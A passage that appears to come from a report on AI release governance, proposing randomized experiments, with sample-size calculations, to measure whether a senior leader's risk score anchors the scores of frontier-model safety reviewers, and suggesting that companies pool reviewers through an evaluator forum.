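
An experiment could isolate the leader's influence on reviewers' scores. All reviewers would score the same old or invented file, but a randomly chosen half would first see a note in which a senior leader scores the risk at 3. Apart from chance, any difference between the two groups' average scores would be the effect of the note. Running the experiment on a live release would expose half of the reviewers to the chief executive's view, which the procedure is meant to prevent.

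The number of reviewers needed depends on Cohen's d, the gap between the groups' averages in standard deviations. Researchers usually want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect that exists, and use a 5% significance level, which limits false alarms to one in twenty when there is no effect. The number in each group is then roughly

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d².

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. The formula gives 24.5 people per group for d = 0.8 and 62.8 for d = 0.5. An exact calculation adds about one person per group, which brings the group sizes to 26 and 64 after rounding up.

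Suppose reviewers who haven't seen the note score the file at 6 on average, and the standard deviation is 1.5 both for them and for reviewers who have seen it. A weight of 0.4 on the leader's view would lower the second group's average by 1.2 points, so d would be 0.8.

| Weight on the leader's view (w) | Difference between groups | d | Reviewers per group | Reviewers in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
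| 0.4 | 1.2 points | 0.8 | 26 | 52 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 points | 0.5 | 64 | 128 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 points | 0.2 | 394 | 788 |

In legal experiments that compared an anchor with no anchor, the average effect size (d) was 0.58. Detecting an effect that size would require about 48 reviewers per group, so a company that planned for an effect of 0.8 might recruit too few.

Few companies have 52 people qualified to review a frontier model. With eight reviewers, four in each group, an experiment would miss an effect of 0.8 more than four times in five, and the company might wrongly conclude that its staff were immune. Running the experiment on live releases would be risky and slow. With one reviewer in each group and a release every 110 days, it would take about eight years to reach 26 per group and 19 years to reach 64.

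Each reviewer could instead judge several files, some with a leader's note and some without, in random order. If reviewers' average scores in the two conditions correlate at 0.5, about 34 reviewers in total would be enough to detect an effect of 0.5, instead of 128. But reviewers who see notes on only some files may guess the study's purpose and resist the notes more than they would at work.

The other solution is for companies to pool their reviewers. If each company could spare eight, seven companies would be enough to detect an effect of 0.8, and 16 would be enough for 0.5. The companies would not have to share confidential results, because all the reviewers could judge the same invented files. Brundage and colleagues describe the AI Evaluator Forum, through which evaluation organisations including METR and Transluce already coordinate on common standards. A body of that kind could run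 the study. It could also recruit its members' staff, who review AI models for a living but do not work for the chief executives whose views they would be shown.
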